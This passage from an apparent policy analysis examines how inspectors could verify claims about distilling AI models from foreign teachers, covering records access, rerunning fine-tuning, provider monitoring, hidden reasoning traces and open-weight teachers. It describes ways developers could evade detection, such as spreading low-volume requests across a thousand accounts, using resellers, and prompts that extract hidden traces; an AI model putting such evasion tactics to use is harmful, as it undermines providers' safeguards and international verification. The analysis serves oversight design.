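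| Origin of post-training data | Moderate, because datasets mix and rewrite text | Much of the training recipe | Relabel teacher text as employees' or the model's own work |
| Inspectors' access to data, code, logs and saved copies | High | Nearly all trade secrets | Prepare a second, consistent set of records |

The list of teachers is easy to provide and immediately useful, since a verifier can compare it with release dates and test results. It is also easy to falsify. A developer that fears a lawsuit or sanctions has a reason to leave Claude off the list, while a state that wants to hide compute has a reason to exaggerate Claude's role. Token counts have the same weakness. A promise to keep the answers from the provider and its government would reduce the incentive to omit teachers, but not the incentive to exaggerate.

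Developers would find it harder to misstate where post-training data came from, because inspectors can examine the text. Scher suggests checking training data with detectors for AI-written text, and lists possible rules about how much synthetic data developers may use and which models may write it. Detectors would struggle with text that another model has rewritten. Inspectors also need to know that the dataset they see is the one the developer used. Researchers have proposed ways to prove this, but Scher does not consider them ready to use yet.

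Access to records is the strongest check, and the draft agreement describes how it could work for large runs. Inspectors may review data and code at the developer's site but may not take storage devices away, and the developer logs what they look at. For developers that won't accept this, Scher describes a weaker arrangement in which they keep records and hand over selected ones on request. A cryptographically signed ledger would make the records harder to alter later, although a developer could still enter false information at the start.

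A verifier could also repeat the declared distillation. The draft agreement lists rerunning declared workloads as one way to check how developers use their chips. The verifier would take the saved copy of the model from just before fine-tuning, train it on the declared text, and check whether it improves as much as the developer claims. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization, one pass costs about $1,000 for the 32-billion-parameter student and about $6,500 for K3 with 7.5 billion tokens. If the gain doesn't appear, the declared text can't explain the excess on its own. This would be a good test for a false claim of distillation, and a list of teachers doesn't allow such a test.

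The rerun is less informative when the developer used the teacher's text during pre-training or followed fine-tuning with a long reinforcement learning run, because repeating those stages takes far more compute. It also can't show where the text came from. A state could train a strong model on hidden chips, use it to write the reasoning traces, and declare them as purchases from an American company. The rerun would succeed, and only the American company's records could show that it never sold those traces.

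### What providers can do

Providers could share access records with a neutral verifier instead of publishing totals. The verifier would compare daily request counts and samples of the answers with the developer's declaration, and neither company would have to see the other's files. This would address the main weakness of the accusations from 2025 and 2026, which was that outsiders couldn't check them. It wouldn't always work, because providers don't keep the text for some business customers, honest customers have a right to privacy, and the provider's records may not identify a developer that got the answers through a reseller.

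Countries could also require providers to look for distillation as it happens. Scher notes that many AI companies already run classifiers on their models' traffic to detect prohibited uses. He expects it to be easy to add a category such as AI research, but very difficult to prove to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covers everything. The same would presumably apply to distillation.

Identity checks make large campaigns more expensive. Erben and colleagues suggest them for companies that rent out chips, modeled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules, and model providers could adopt them too. The record so far isn't encouraging. Anthropic's count of Moonshot's exchanges rose about sevenfold between its February and September 2026 disclosures. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the February disclosure clearly didn't stop the traffic.

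A careful developer wouldn't need such conspicuous volumes. The accounts in Anthropic's June letter averaged 26 exchanges a day. At that rate and 10,000 tokens per exchange, 1,000 accounts could collect 4 billion tokens in 15 days, which is about as many as the models distilled from R1 were trained on. If only 1,000 tokens of each exchange were new text from the teacher model, the same accounts would need five months. Either way, each account would look like an ordinary customer's, so the provider would have to find the link between them.

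**Hiding reasoning traces** withholds the most valuable text, so a developer distilling the model has to work harder to get it. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this reduces a student model's gains at the frontier. OpenAI hid o1's traces from the start, but DeepSeek still released R1 within months, and CNAS reports that some prompts can extract hidden traces. Hiding traces also makes it harder for outsiders to test statistically whether a suspected student was distilled from the model.

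**Altered responses** are a more aggressive defence. A provider could give suspected accounts worse answers, or reword answers so that they help people as much but teach a student model less. Wrong answers may do less damage than expected. Almost half the solutions in the s1 dataset were incorrect, and the student still improved greatly. Developers also filter out wrong answers where they can check them. Subtler changes might get past the filters, but providers would risk harming honest customers whose accounts look suspicious. Uncertainty about whether answers have been altered could still deter some developers, who already struggle to predict which teacher's outputs will help.

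In Interconnects, Lambert argues that fully restricting distillation seems almost impossible, even with these measures combined, because customers can spread their requests over many accounts and services. He thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect. A provider could keep its best model inside its own products, but Lambert expects no leading company to stop selling API access soon, because he considers it a fundamental part of what they offer. He adds that providers' terms have long banned using outputs to build competing models, and that no provider had acted against smaller developers who did so. Lambert helped build an open model that relied heavily on synthetic data, so he has an interest in the question. Still, the growth in Anthropic's counts after February supports him.

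Imperfect barriers can still help a verifier. If a developer needs thousands of false accounts to collect a large dataset, it leaves more evidence than it would with one legitimate account. But the barriers could also push developers towards resellers and second-hand transcripts, which are harder to trace.

### Teachers with published weights

None of these measures applies to an open-weight teacher. Anyone can run the model without contacting its developer, so the developer has no access records to share. Download counts don't show what people did with the files.

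The computation for running the teacher moves to the student's country, but it is small. Writing 4 billion tokens with R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The 16 H100s in an unmonitored cluster, running at 10% of their peak speed, would generate that text in a little over two days. Training the 32-billion-parameter student would take another 13 hours. Under the draft agreement, a developer could therefore do both steps within three days without reporting anything or using a declared facility.

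Other evidence is better when the teacher is open-weight than when it is closed. An examiner can download the same model, generate as many full reasoning traces as the statistical tests need, and measure exactly how capable the teacher is. The developer also has less reason to conceal the teacher if its licence permits distillation. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by several months, so a student well ahead of every open-weight model must have gained some of its capability from another source, such as a closed teacher or its own reinforcement learning.

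Whether an open-weight teacher is foreign depends on the country under investigation. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the teacher of a Chinese student model may already be counted in China's total even if the student's developer does not declare it. For most other countries, almost any strong open-weight teacher would be foreign, and the developer's declaration may be the only record that it was used.
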